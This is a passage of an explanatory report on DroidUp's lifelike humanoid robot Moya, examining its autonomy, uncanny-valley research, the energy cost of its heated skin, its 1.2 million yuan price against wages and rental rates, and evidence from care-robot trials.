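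DroidUp has not disclosed which language model its DroidSoul software uses or where the model runs. Qingxin Yichuang says its companion robot handles walking and obstacles on board and sends conversation to remote computers, which is a common arrangement. If Moya works this way, it would keep its balance if the network failed but might be unable to talk.

### How much did Moya do by itself?

New Atlas reports that Moya's camera and AI let it respond in real time to people in front of it. In June, ITBear distinguished such reactions from the robot's preset performances. Eye contact is the most believable of these reactions, because face-tracking software is old and reliable. Nodding and smiling would be just as easy to automate, script or trigger by hand, so they are little evidence of understanding.

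These accounts don't establish whether anyone was controlling Moya remotely. Robotics companies often use remote control to collect training data and run demonstrations. In January 2024, viewers of a video in which Tesla's Optimus folded a shirt noticed a gloved human hand making the same movements at the edge of the frame. No similar evidence has emerged about Moya, and DroidUp may well have shown it working alone. The company could demonstrate this by letting strangers ask Moya their own questions in a noisy room, with no staff near a control panel.

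Scripted behaviour remains normal in the industry. *China Science Daily*'s *仿生机器人聚焦智能中枢谋求场景突破* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that many service robots can still perform only preset movements and struggle to interact naturally. The article also promotes Zhonglu Technology, a newcomer that has finished a prototype lifelike robot and plans to test it in hotels, so it may understate what existing robots can do. But its description fits Li's view that developers are still refining lifelike robots' gaze and small expressions.

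### Experiments on the uncanny valley

There is good evidence that robots' faces can fall into an uncanny valley. Maya Mathur and David Reichling collected pictures of 80 real robots' faces for *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (2016). Some people rated how human or mechanical each face looked, and others rated how likeable it was. Likeability rose as the faces became more human, then fell sharply, and rose again for the most human ones. In a second task, participants decided how much money to entrust to each robot, and the valley affected these decisions too. This matters for a robot that would work at the front desk of a museum or bank.

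Alexander Diel, Sarah Weigelt and Karl MacDorman combined 247 results from 72 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (2022). The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. The studies used many materials, including photographs, computer renderings, deliberately distorted faces and blends of two images, and distorted faces produced the strongest reaction. The average shows that an artificial face can easily put people off, but not where Moya's face falls on the curve.

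Missing facial movement may be part of the cause. In *Facial Expression of Emotion and Perception of the Uncanny Valley in Virtual Characters* (2011), Angela Tinwell and colleagues compared animated faces that moved fully with ones whose foreheads and eyelids stayed still. People found the partly still faces more uncanny, and how much more depended on the emotion. If the same is true of silicone faces, DroidUp should care more about Moya's eyelids and brow than about its number of motors. SlashGear reports that Moya can slightly raise an eyebrow.

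Most of this work used pictures or animations, and the case against the uncanny valley is stronger when people meet a robot in person. *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck et al., 2009) compared reactions to Hiroshi Ishiguro and to his robot copy. Participants could tell which was human, but they did not like the robot significantly less, and its movement did not make it less likeable. Ishiguro built the robot and co-wrote the paper, so the study should be repeated independently. The result also may not apply to robots that walk, because this one stayed seated.

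Familiarity also helps. In *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley* (2015), Jakub Złotowski and colleagues had people interact several times with either a very lifelike robot or a plainly mechanical one. Both robots seemed less eerie after repeated meetings. How much people liked a robot depended mainly on whether it behaved in a friendly way, and this mattered more for the mechanical one.

These experiments suggest that Moya is more likely to unsettle people when they first meet it than after they get to know it. That is a problem for its best-documented job, giving directions in a station, because a visitor meets the robot once, for perhaps half a minute, and has no time to get used to it. People who see it every day might stop noticing what bothered them at first. Mori advised designers to avoid the uncanny valley by aiming for a moderate human likeness that is attractive without being deceptive.

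### Soft, heated skin

DroidUp keeps the silicone over Moya's padding at 32–36 °C, close to the temperature of human skin. Some reports call this body temperature, but the inside of a healthy human body is about 37 °C. DroidUp has not explained how it heats the silicone. The usual method would be to put thin electric heating elements under it, with sensors that switch them off when it is warm enough. The shut-off must be reliable because human skin can burn at around 44 °C if contact lasts for hours.

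How warm an object feels depends on how quickly it takes heat from the hand as well as on its temperature. For the first moment of contact, physicists estimate the temperature where two materials meet as

T = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂) ÷ (e₁ + e₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the two materials and e₁ and e₂ their effusivities, a measure of how readily each gives up or absorbs heat. In rough figures, skin has an effusivity of 1,200, silicone 500 and stainless steel 7,500. If a hand at 33 °C touches objects in a room at 22 °C, its surface drops to about 23.5 °C on steel but only to about 30 °C on unheated silicone. On silicone heated to 34 °C it stays at about 33 °C. Silicone alone therefore prevents most of the chill people expect from a machine, as a plastic shell would, and the heater adds the last three degrees or so. The difference is noticeable, but it is smaller than the phrase "warm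 skin" implies.

### What the heating would cost in energy

A clothed adult resting in a comfortable room gives off about 100 watts of heat. A robot of similar size and clothing, with its whole skin at a similar temperature, would lose heat at about the same rate. Over the six hours that DroidUp claims Walker 3 can run, that is about 0.6 kilowatt-hours (100 W × 6 h).

That is probably an upper estimate. About a quarter of a person's heat leaves through breath and evaporating moisture, which a robot does not have, and heat from Moya's motors and computers can help warm the skin. Li has complained that silicone and clothing make it hard for lifelike robots to get rid of heat. Moya might also heat only the parts that people are likely to touch. Bare skin in a room at 22 °C loses roughly 100 watts per square metre, so heating the face, neck and hands, which total about 0.2 square metres, would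 take about 20 watts, or 0.12 kilowatt-hours over six hours. All these figures would be higher in a draughty station in winter.

DroidUp hasn't published Moya's battery capacity, but figures are available for other humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives 2.3 kilowatt-hours for Figure 03, made by the American company Figure, and 1.22 kilowatt-hours for the T800, made by the Chinese company EngineAI. LimX lists its humanoid's battery as 9,500 milliamp-hours, or about 0.46 kilowatt-hours if it runs at 48 volts.

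| Humanoid | Battery | Share needed to heat the whole body for six hours | Share needed to heat face, neck and hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 26% | 5% |
| EngineAI T800 | 1.22 kWh | 49% | 10% |
| LimX humanoid | about 0.46 kWh (estimated) | 130% | 26% |

Moya is unlikely to have a battery as large as Figure 03's. At about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack would weigh 11 or 12 kilograms, over a third of the robot's total weight. If Moya instead has a one-kilowatt-hour battery, weighing about 5 kilograms, that lasts six hours without heating, the robot uses 167 watts on average. Another 100 watts for heating would cut the running time to 3 hours 45 minutes, while 20 watts would cut it to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Heating the hands and face would therefore shorten the running time only slightly, but heating the whole body could take away a large part of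 a light robot's working day. A robot that stands at a desk could avoid the problem by staying plugged in.

### Does warmth make people feel closer to a robot?

Mori's essay gave an early argument for warm skin when it described the shock of shaking a realistic artificial hand and finding it limp and cold. By that reasoning, Moya's heater removes one of the mismatches that make lifelike things unsettling. Kurt Knutsson, a technology journalist quoted by Financial News, instead regards warmth as one of the clear signs that distinguish people from machines, and he fears that losing that sign will spread discomfort.

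In the best-known experiment on warmth, people clearly preferred hugging a soft, warm robot to hugging a hard, cold one. *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs*, by Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker (2019), reports on 30 people who each hugged a large research robot twelve times. For three of the hugs, the researchers made the robot's body hard and cold, soft and cold, or soft and warm. For the other nine, they varied how hard and how long it squeezed. People also liked the robot to squeeze them and to let go as soon as they wanted to stop. The researchers did not test a hard, warm robot, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of heat from that of padding. The participants were also fairly young and technically minded, and they had volunteered to hug a robot.

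In a smaller study, *Can You Hold My Hand?* (2012), Jiaqi Nie and colleagues had 39 people watch a frightening film beside a small robot, and varied whether they held its hand and whether the hand was warm. Those who held a warm hand reported more friendship and trust towards the robot. With only about 13 people in each group, a few unusual participants could have changed the result.

*Communication via Warm Haptic Interfaces Does Not Increase Social Warmth* (2018), by Christian Willemse, Dirk Heylen and Jan van Erp, found no such effect. The researchers studied devices that let people send touch to each other at a distance, so the result applies to Moya only indirectly.

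The broader theory behind warm robots has weaker support, and its most famous experiment did not hold up when repeated. Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported in *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2008) that, among 41 participants, those who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger to be kinder than those who had held an iced one. Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated that experiment with 128 people and a companion experiment on heat pads with 177. They reported in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2019) that both effects were close to zero. New Atlas supports Moya's heated skin by saying that "many studies" link the temperature of touch to kinship, but it names none.

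DroidUp can reasonably expect a heater to make Moya more pleasant to touch, especially together with its padding. It has much weaker grounds for Li's hope that people will connect with a warm robot as they would with a living being. DroidUp could test this cheaply in its showroom by switching the heater off for half the visitors and asking everyone the same questions.

### Reactions to the videos

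Public reaction has been mixed from the start, though the evidence is anecdotal. In China, some social media users were impressed by Moya's realism and others were uncomfortable with how closely its movements resembled a person's, according to the *South China Morning Post* as cited by Asia Business Daily. Abroad, one commenter quoted by TechRadar said they would throw the robot off the balcony if it took two steps towards the bed, and another suggested using it to deter burglars. Commenters quoted by Financial News feared for humanity. One New Atlas reader said he was in love. By April, eWeek was describing both awe and unease worldwide.

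These comments don't show what share of people dislike Moya. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and journalists tend to choose the funniest or angriest remarks. Many commenters had also read a headline calling the robot creepy before they watched the video. DroidUp could still learn from the comments by separating complaints about faults it can fix, such as the alignment of the eyes and the pasty skin, from objections to any machine that resembles a person.

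The warmest account of Moya comes from reporters who saw it in person at a company event. Financial News quotes them as saying that when Moya makes eye contact "you almost feel a sense of human connection". Being the company's guests probably made them more generous. Still, their reaction is consistent with the experiments in which lifelike robots did better in person than in pictures, and almost everyone else who has judged Moya so far has seen it only on a screen.

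## Who could justify paying 1.2 million yuan?

Hardly any employer could save enough in wages to recover Moya's price of 1.2 million yuan. If the robot lasts five years and works ordinary office hours, it costs about 180 yuan an hour, roughly four times as much as an average worker in a private Chinese company. The price makes more sense for a buyer who wants publicity or a research instrument, or for a rental firm that can rent it out at least 100 days a year.

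### Where the price comes from

DroidUp does not appear to have published the price. eWeek took it from the *South China Morning Post*'s video coverage and called it a "starting price". The launch statement that New Atlas quotes contains no price, and the outlets that repeat the figure don't name anyone at the company as its source, though the newspaper may well have got it from DroidUp at the launch. If "starting price" is accurate, a Moya with a customised face or body would cost more.

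Most of the conflicting figures come from confusion between the Chinese yuan and the Japanese yen, which share the sign ¥. TechRadar used the sign and converted the price into dollars correctly. tech360.tv's *Biomimetic AI Robot Moya Debuts, Boasts 92% Human-Like Walk* gave the price as "JPY 1.2 million". Stuff's *Meet Moya, the warm-skinned AI robot* gave it as 1.2 million yen, but also as over $170,000, which is right only for yuan. 1.2 million yen is a little under $8,000. Da Costa's estimate of about $9,000 may come from the same mistake. Financial News gave $176,000, which is close enough for exchange rates to explain the difference.

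*DroidUp Moya Review* (Fankhauser, 2026) recommends the robot at $173,000 to hospitals, care homes and expensive hotels. The review dates from the spring, months before sales were due to begin, so it can't be based on customers' experience. It also puts the first batch at about 50 robots. A batch that small would help explain the price. If developing Moya had cost 20 million yuan, for example, DroidUp would need to recover 400,000 yuan from each of 50 robots but only 20,000 from each of 1,000.

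### Li's "healthy" price

Four months before Moya's launch, Li Qingdu called 150,000 yuan a healthy price for a humanoid, which is an eighth of what Moya costs. He told Zhang that prices should settle, as the iPhone's has, at a level high enough to pay for new development and low enough to keep people buying.

In the same interview, Li compared robots to cars, which come in cheap, expensive and specialised models. That comparison could support a higher price for Moya, a specialised walking robot with a moving face and heated skin. But Li also said that robots used in healthcare, care of the elderly, and greeting and guiding have to create the value that buyers expect, and he repeated that 150,000 yuan was a healthy price. DroidUp now proposes Moya for the same kinds of work. Its face and skin justify a higher price there only if they make the robot better at the job, and DroidUp has published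 no evidence that they do.

He also warned that when prices fall too far, makers can't guarantee quality or repairs, and a customer may "find that the company no longer exists". The danger is real in China, which had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, according to a government count cited in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). But low prices don't always weaken a maker. Unitree, one of the two largest, raised its gross margin from 44 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025 while cutting prices, according to *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026).

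Paying 1.2 million yuan wouldn't protect a buyer if DroidUp closed. The company is young and has modest funding, and Moya's owner would probably depend on it for replacement skin, facial parts and software. The owner would also lose far more money than someone whose cheap robot lost its support.

Prices have fallen since Li spoke. Chan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the average Chinese humanoid cost $46,000 in 2025, or roughly 310,000 yuan. In April 2026 Unitree began selling a two-armed model from 26,900 yuan. EngineAI charged 180,000 yuan for its basic full-sized humanoid in June, and by August it put the cost of a general-purpose one below 100,000, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). Buyers who want a lifelike robot also have cheaper options. UBTech's U1 series costs between 119,800 and 990,000 yuan, according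 to 南方+'s *超仿生人形机器人来了，售价11.98万起* (2026).

### What an hour of Moya's work would cost

To compare a robot with an employee, a buyer can spread its price and upkeep over the hours it works:

cost per hour = price × (1 ÷ years of life + yearly upkeep rate) ÷ hours worked per year

Suppose Moya lasts five years, has no resale value, and needs repairs, insurance and software costing 10 per cent of its price each year. It would then cost 360,000 yuan a year, with 240,000 in depreciation and 120,000 in upkeep. If it worked 2,000 hours a year, or 250 eight-hour days, that would be 180 yuan an hour. A 150,000-yuan robot would cost 22.5 yuan an hour on the same terms. Electricity would add less than one yuan an hour to either.

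DroidUp has not published a service life or a maintenance price, so both assumptions are guesses. Upkeep could easily be higher for a robot whose silicone skin hundreds of people touch.

China's National Bureau of Statistics put the average annual wage in 2024 at 69,476 yuan in private urban companies and 124,110 yuan at other urban employers, which include state-owned enterprises and foreign firms. If social insurance adds about 30 per cent to the employer's bill, an hour of work costs about 45 yuan in the first group and 81 in the second. These averages cover every occupation, and receptionists and care workers probably earn less in most cities, so the comparison favours Moya. Even so, Moya costs more than twice as much per hour as a worker in the better-paid group.

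Moya would have to work 8,000 hours a year, or nearly 22 hours a day, to bring its cost down to 45 yuan an hour. DroidUp could instead cut the price to about 300,000 yuan. Both calculations assume that the robot does the whole job, but a receptionist also signs for parcels, calms angry visitors and notices when somebody is unwell. A robot that took over half of the work would break even at about 150,000 yuan, the price Li calls healthy.

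The result changes a good deal with the robot's lifetime and working hours:

| Useful life | Moya, 1,000 hours a year | Moya, 2,000 hours | Moya, 4,000 hours | 150,000-yuan robot, 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 720 yuan/hour | 360 | 180 | 45 |
| 3 years | 520 | 260 | 130 | 32.5 |
| 5 years | 360 | 180 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 10 years | 240 | 120 | 60 | 15 |

Moya costs more than 45 yuan in every combination in the table. The most favourable one, 4,000 hours a year for ten years, requires 11 hours of use every day. Moya would have to spend part of each day plugged in, because DroidUp claims only six hours of battery life for the Walker 3 it is built on.

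Ten years is also very optimistic, because a humanoid can lose its value long before it wears out. The *Yangcheng Evening News* found that early research models from Unitree and other makers were reselling for 30,000 to 60,000 yuan, after costing 300,000 to 800,000 about two years earlier. If Moya lost 90 per cent of its price in two years, an owner who then sold it would have paid 330 yuan per hour of work. Those older robots were engineering prototypes, and a finished product may hold its value better. Still, newer humanoids are getting cheaper so quickly that five years looks like the longest sensible estimate.

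### If someone has to watch the robot

These figures don't include the wages of anyone who may have to supervise Moya. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province, when a boy climbed over the safety cordon and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts routine. Staff had repeatedly told the crowd to keep back, according to Caijing's *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成* (2026). Moya moves more gently, but its warm skin gives children a reason to approach and touch it. Robots are supervised outside shows too. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing that sends a robot to people's homes with a human cleaner.

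A rental trader in Hangzhou charges 300 yuan a day for an operator to accompany a robot dog, or 37.5 yuan an hour over an eight-hour day, according to *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元* (Cai, 2026). With a full-time attendant at that rate, Moya would cost about 218 yuan an hour, and the 150,000-yuan robot would cost about 60 yuan.

The attendant matters more for the cheaper robot. With its own attendant, that robot costs 60 yuan an hour, more than the average private-sector employee it was supposed to replace. If one attendant could watch four robots, the cost would fall to about 32 yuan, again less than the employee's. Moya would cost more than the employee even without an attendant.

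Insurance, another part of the upkeep, is hard to estimate because insurers have few past claims on which to base a premium. A rental trader in Shandong told Caijing that contracts seldom settle who is liable for accidents, so rental firms usually accept all the blame to keep their customers. In April 2026 the insurer PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan for a rented robot that fell over, the first claim of its kind in China. If a fall tore Moya's face, the repair could cost much more.

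### Buyers who have other reasons

Many organisations that bought humanoids in 2025 were not trying to save on wages. Chinese customers placed orders worth more than 2 billion yuan that year, and many came from state-owned enterprises, according to Morgan Stanley's figures in Chan's article. They wanted the robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Company and university laboratories bought humanoids for research. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that most humanoids were still "performative rather than functional".

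State-owned enterprises are plausible customers for Moya. A state bank or museum may want to look modern or support a local company, and it doesn't have to prove that the robot is cheaper than a receptionist. Public bodies also have some interest in guide robots. TechRadar reports that UBTech won a contract to supply humanoids that will direct travellers at a crossing on the border with Vietnam. But a state buyer can get the same modern image from a plain humanoid for about a million yuan less, so DroidUp has to persuade it that a human face is worth the difference.

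Some private businesses will consider expensive humanoids too. Matrix Robotics, another Shanghai start-up, prices a robot roughly as tall as Moya at about $99,000, and its founder told Chan that coffee chains and hotels were among the customers who had placed some 1,000 orders. That robot has hands made for fine work, so a coffee chain could hope to use it behind the counter. DroidUp has shown Moya smiling and walking, but not doing fine work with its hands.

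A showroom or shopping centre can sensibly compare Moya with advertising. The robot would cover its yearly cost of 360,000 yuan if it brought in 12,000 extra visitors who each yielded 30 yuan in profit. But it is hard to know how many visitors came because of the robot, and how many would come in the second year. Caijing reports that customers who once paid just to put a humanoid on stage now ask what it can do besides dance and pose for photographs. Somebody who buys Moya for its novelty should therefore expect it to be useful for perhaps one or two years, even if it still works after that.

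Performance is the use with the clearest income. Shenzhen Government Online reports that robots there earn 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a show. At 4,000 yuan, Moya would need 90 bookings a year to cover its cost over five years, not counting transport, staff and a venue. A popular robot could manage that, but the Shenzhen robots dance, and audiences may pay less to watch one that mainly smiles and makes eye contact. Moya would do better in a play or at a brand's reception, where people have time to look at its face.

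A university laboratory might have the best reason to buy one. Researchers who study how people respond to lifelike robots need a body that walks, a face that moves and a heater they can turn off, and they would otherwise have to build these themselves. They could treat 1.2 million yuan as the price of a research instrument. But there are too few such laboratories to sustain a company that once hoped to make thousands of robots a year.

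### Renting instead of buying

Most businesses that want a humanoid for an event only need to rent one. Botshare (Qingtianzu in Chinese) is a rental platform that AgiBot and other robotics companies launched on 22 December 2025. In its first three weeks it attracted more than 200,000 registered users and averaged over 200 orders a day, according to Wenhui Daily's *World's first robot leasing platform secures seed funding* (2026). The gap between registrations and orders suggests that many users were only browsing.

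Investors have still been enthusiastic. National Business Daily's *有公司一年七轮融资，机器人租赁火了！* (2026) reports that Botshare announced a valuation of 7 billion yuan in May and completed its seventh funding round of the year in November. The research firm iiMedia expects China's robot rental market to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. Its chief analyst, Zhang Yi, says that curiosity still drives most of the demand, which comes mainly from commercial shows and exhibitions. He says regular work has yet to develop.

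Rents have dropped sharply. Renting a humanoid cost 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a day at the start of 2025. By October 2026, Cai found Unitree's dancing U2 renting for about 3,000 yuan and its more basic G1 for about 2,000. ITHome's *消息称人形机器人租赁价格大跳水* (2026) reports rents below 1,000 yuan that month, with Unitree humanoids starting at 289. But the lowest advertised prices can mislead. One trader admitted to Caijing that an offer of 200 to 300 yuan was only meant to attract customers.

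Much of the fall is due to increased supply. China had about 153,000 robot rental businesses in April 2026, over 50 per cent more than a year earlier, and they mostly offered the same dances, photographs and greetings. More than 90 per cent of the rental stalls in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, have closed, according to *机器人行业卸下租赁“缓冲垫”* (机器最前线, 2026).

A rental firm that bought Moya could charge a similar rate only if it found plenty of customers. It would have to recover 360,000 yuan a year, which is 3,600 yuan a day if it rented the robot out on 100 days a year, or 7,200 on 50. If Moya lost 90 per cent of its value in two years, the firm would need 6,600 yuan a day over 100 days a year. These sums exclude delivery, an operator and profit. The firm might be able to charge more for a while because a lifelike robot is unusual, but the U2 was once unusual too, and its rent has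 since fallen a lot.

Ordinary humanoids are already taking on the work DroidUp proposes for Moya. Caijing reports that shops rented AgiBot's Lingxi robots as "manager for a day" during the National Day holiday in October 2026 to direct customers and answer product questions. Botshare wants to charge for the work a robot completes instead of by the day. Phoenix Tech's *像调用云服务一样调用机器人* (2026) describes Botshare's proposed unit, the "Worken", as a standard piece of work that a customer can measure and buy.

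Such pricing would make Moya's cost clear. If Moya cost 180 yuan an hour and answered 20 enquiries in that time, each enquiry would cost 9 yuan, against 2.25 yuan for an employee who costs 45 yuan an hour and answers as many. To justify the higher rate, Moya would need to answer four times as many enquiries an hour, or give answers worth four times as much to the customer.

A museum interested in Moya would do better to rent one first, if DroidUp or a platform offers it. At 5,000 yuan a day, a week would cost 35,000 yuan, about 3 per cent of the purchase price. Staff could count how many questions the robot answered correctly and how often they had to step in, then repeat the test with a plain humanoid at the same desk the following week.

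## Could Moya be useful in hospitals and care homes?

Moya might be able to greet people, give reminders and help run group activities. It is too light to lift an adult, and DroidUp has not shown that its hands could wash or feed anyone. Trials of social robots in care have found small and uncertain benefits, mostly with robots that look like animals or toys. China is short of millions of care workers, but much care work is physical.

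### Lifting, washing and feeding

A robot that lifts a person has to keep their combined weight above its feet, however strong its arms are. For a robot standing still, the limit is

largest load = robot's mass × (distance of its centre of mass behind its toes ÷ distance of the load in front of its toes)

Moya weighs 32 kilograms. If it leaned back until that weight rested over its heels, 0.25 metres behind its toes, and held a resident 0.3 metres in front of its toes, it would tip forward with anyone heavier than about 27 kilograms. Almost all adults weigh more than that.

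Moya would also be poor support for someone to lean on. If its centre of mass is 0.12 metres behind its toes, a steady pull of about 38 newtons on an arm one metre above the floor would tip it, unless it stepped forward in time. That is roughly the weight of a four-kilogram shopping bag, and a person who stumbles pulls much harder. Moya's low weight makes it less dangerous when it falls, but also easier to pull over.

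Washing and feeding take less strength but more skill. To feed someone safely, a robot must keep a spoon level, notice whether the person has swallowed and stop at the first cough. DroidUp has not published any handling tests or said whether Moya's heated skin can get wet. A hospital would also have to disinfect the robot's silicone, hair and clothes between patients.

Simpler machines already help with this work. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) describes a care home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, that used to need two carers to bathe a bedridden resident and now needs one because it bought a mobile shower system. *Guangming Daily*'s *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (2026) reports that a family in Wuhan can now sleep through the night after paying 38,000 yuan for a machine that deals with a bedridden relative's urine and faeces. A care home could buy 31 of those machines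 for the price of one Moya.

Carers can also wear a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps them lift. ULS Robotics in Shanghai makes one that weighs five kilograms and, the company says, provides up to 30 kilograms of support with a load. Xie Hongjun, who looks after six residents at a Shanghai nursing home, told China Daily that it takes strain off her waist when she lifts people (*'Sympathetic' humanoids at vanguard of robot solutions to elderly care*, 2025).

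### Deliveries and alarms

Moya could perhaps carry a cup or a box of pills, but a wheeled robot with shelves can carry more and doesn't have to balance. Even those robots have trouble in care homes. In Xi'an, one delivered meals to residents' rooms, but many residents went back to walking to the canteen. One resident told *Guangming Daily* that the robot spoke too fast and sometimes stopped at the wrong door.

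Reminders and emergency calls don't require a body. Han Gang, a 70-year-old volunteer in Nanjing, tried a hand-sized companion robot for *Yangtse Evening Post*'s *养老我来验* (2026). He valued its emergency button above its conversation, because someone he knew had died after an accident at home. In Hefei, door sensors and smoke detectors cover more than 600 older people who live alone. They produce about a dozen alerts a day, which local staff or relatives follow up, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026).

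When someone falls, the help that follows a robot's alert matters most. When a man in Chongqing slipped in his bathroom one night, his companion robot alerted his son, who was in another city. A social worker arrived ten minutes later and took him to hospital. Moya could walk to someone who had fallen, but it could not get them up.

### Conversation in a noisy room

Moya is better suited to social tasks, provided it can understand what people say. *Guangming Daily* reports that some companion robots recognise 95 per cent of speech in the laboratory but less than 60 per cent in care homes, where rooms are noisy and residents may have strong dialects or slurred speech. One team in Guangzhou recorded common commands in Cantonese and Hakka and raised recognition from about 60 to 90 per cent in three months.

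A home trial in Hangzhou suggests that clear speech and a definite purpose matter more than looks. Researchers led by Tsinghua University gave 30 households two small robots, one that plays board games and one that chats and tells stories. After two months, many households used the game robot more, according to *Zhejiang Daily*'s *陪伴之外，智能体将改变什么* (2026). The game robot was louder and clearer, while the chatting robot sometimes misheard strong accents and gave irrelevant answers. Even so, most participants said they saw the robots more as partners than appliances.

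Shenzhen Nursing Home has used robots since 2019, and its vice-president, Wang Yuanyuan, says they are increasingly important for company and counselling. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots there reciting poetry, leading tai chi and playing Chinese chess. These activities are close to what Moya might do. But the article relies on the home's management and robot companies, and gives no measurements of residents' mood or staff workload.

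### What trials have found

The largest trial of a social robot in dementia care tested PARO, a robotic seal. Wendy Moyle and colleagues' *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017) covers 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The researchers randomly assigned each facility to PARO, an identical seal with its robotics switched off, or usual care. Residents in the first two groups had a seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.

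Residents with the working robot seal, PARO, looked at it more and talked more than those with a switched-off one, but PARO had no other advantage over the switched-off seal. On video, residents with PARO also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, but a standard questionnaire showed no difference in agitation between the groups. An economic analysis of the same trial, by Merehau Mervin and colleagues (2018), found that the switched-off seal was slightly better value for money.

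A resident may enjoy Moya's company for reasons that have little to do with its motors or price, which should concern DroidUp. To find out what the expensive parts add, researchers would have to compare Moya with a cheaper robot or a person leading the same activity.

More recent evidence is no stronger. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. The review could combine results for seven outcomes, including depression, quality of life and pain, but found a statistically significant benefit only for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, apathy and delusions in people with dementia. The average improvement was small to moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations. When the researchers left out each of the six trials behind this result in turn, it lost statistical significance in five cases.

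That average comes from past trials. A care home deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know what might happen in its own building, which also depends on how much the results vary between places:

likely range = average ± t × √(variance between trials + standard error²)

Here t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials and is about 2.57 for six. With a variance of 0.088 and a standard error of about 0.16, the range is −0.42 to 1.30. The effect in the next home could therefore be a large benefit, no benefit, or some harm. Kim and Jeon concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use, and that robots should add to human care instead of replacing it.

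The largest benefit for these symptoms, 1.05 standard deviations, came from a four-month trial of Joy for All pets, battery-powered cats and dogs that cost well under $200. Humanoids appeared in 16 of the 34 trials, but the models Kim and Jeon name, such as NAO and Pepper, are child-sized or smaller and obviously robots. *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* describes a Spanish trial that compared the 58-centimetre NAO with PARO and usual care among 101 nursing home residents. The trial found no effect on residents' overall neuropsychiatric symptoms.

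Some small trials have had more encouraging results. Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with dementia at two South Korean day centres. Half had twelve 50-minute sessions with the robot, and their cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the other half. But the other half received only usual care, so the ten hours of organised activity may have helped as much as the robot did.

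The best evidence for hospitals concerns frightened children. In one trial that Kim and Jeon reviewed, the robot NAO moderately reduced children's distress while staff inserted a drip. In another, healthy children under stress had a larger drop in good mood with a robot than without one. NAO looks like a toy, and a sick child might react quite differently to Moya, which is adult-sized and has a silicone face.

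DroidUp could run a useful trial. It would need about 83 people in each group (16 ÷ 0.44²) to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Residents of the same home tend to resemble one another, which might raise that to about 140 per group. With 15 participants per home, the trial would need roughly 20 homes. Ten could receive a Moya at the start and the others six months later, so DroidUp would need ten robots, worth 12 million yuan at the reported price.

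### Nadine at the bingo table

Nadine, the seated lifelike robot from Singapore, is the closest precedent for Moya in a care home. In *Does elderly enjoy playing Bingo with a robot?*, Mishra, Tulsulkar and colleagues (2021) had it run bingo for 29 residents of a Singapore nursing home. It called the numbers in English and Mandarin, showed them on a television, checked winning cards and applauded the winners. Care staff supervised every session and could adjust the game on a touch screen.

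The researchers filmed 24 games hosted by Nadine and two hosted by staff, and used software to analyse the residents' faces. The average probability that a visible face was smiling was 1.9 per cent with Nadine and 1.0 per cent with staff. Residents moved slightly less with Nadine. The staff's movement score fell by 37 per cent, which suggests that the robot saved them some effort during the game, although the study did not measure their total working time.

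Two games are a very small baseline. The analysis also counted recordings of the same game from different cameras as separate results, so 26 games produced 65 results and the findings looked more certain than they were. Nadine's games also had music, cheering sounds and a television display, any of which could have made people smile. One of the researchers, Nadia Magnenat Thalmann, had created the robot. Still, smiling did not decline over the 24 sessions, so residents showed no sign of tiring of Nadine or becoming more uncomfortable with it.

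Moya could also try hosting bingo, though its legs would add little. Before paying 1.2 million yuan for a robot to do this, a care home should try using the television, the music and the buzzers without one.

### Who looks after the robot?

In Japan, robots meant to relieve care workers have sometimes given them more work. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a care home that was trying out the lifting machine Hug, the child-sized humanoid Pepper, and PARO. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, he describes the attempts to introduce them as failures.

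Wright found that the robots added tasks and raised costs. Staff thought Hug was cumbersome to wheel between rooms. When Pepper led exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to encourage the residents. Staff also had to watch PARO, because one resident tried to pull off its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it. Wright studied only one home, and the robots were older than Moya, but better software would not remove the work of moving, cleaning and charging a robot.

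Other Japanese research is more favourable. Studies cited by the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) link robots in care to some extra jobs and fewer problems with staff turnover. But many of the robots in Japanese care homes are monitors and lifting aids, so the studies are weaker evidence for a machine that mainly provides company.

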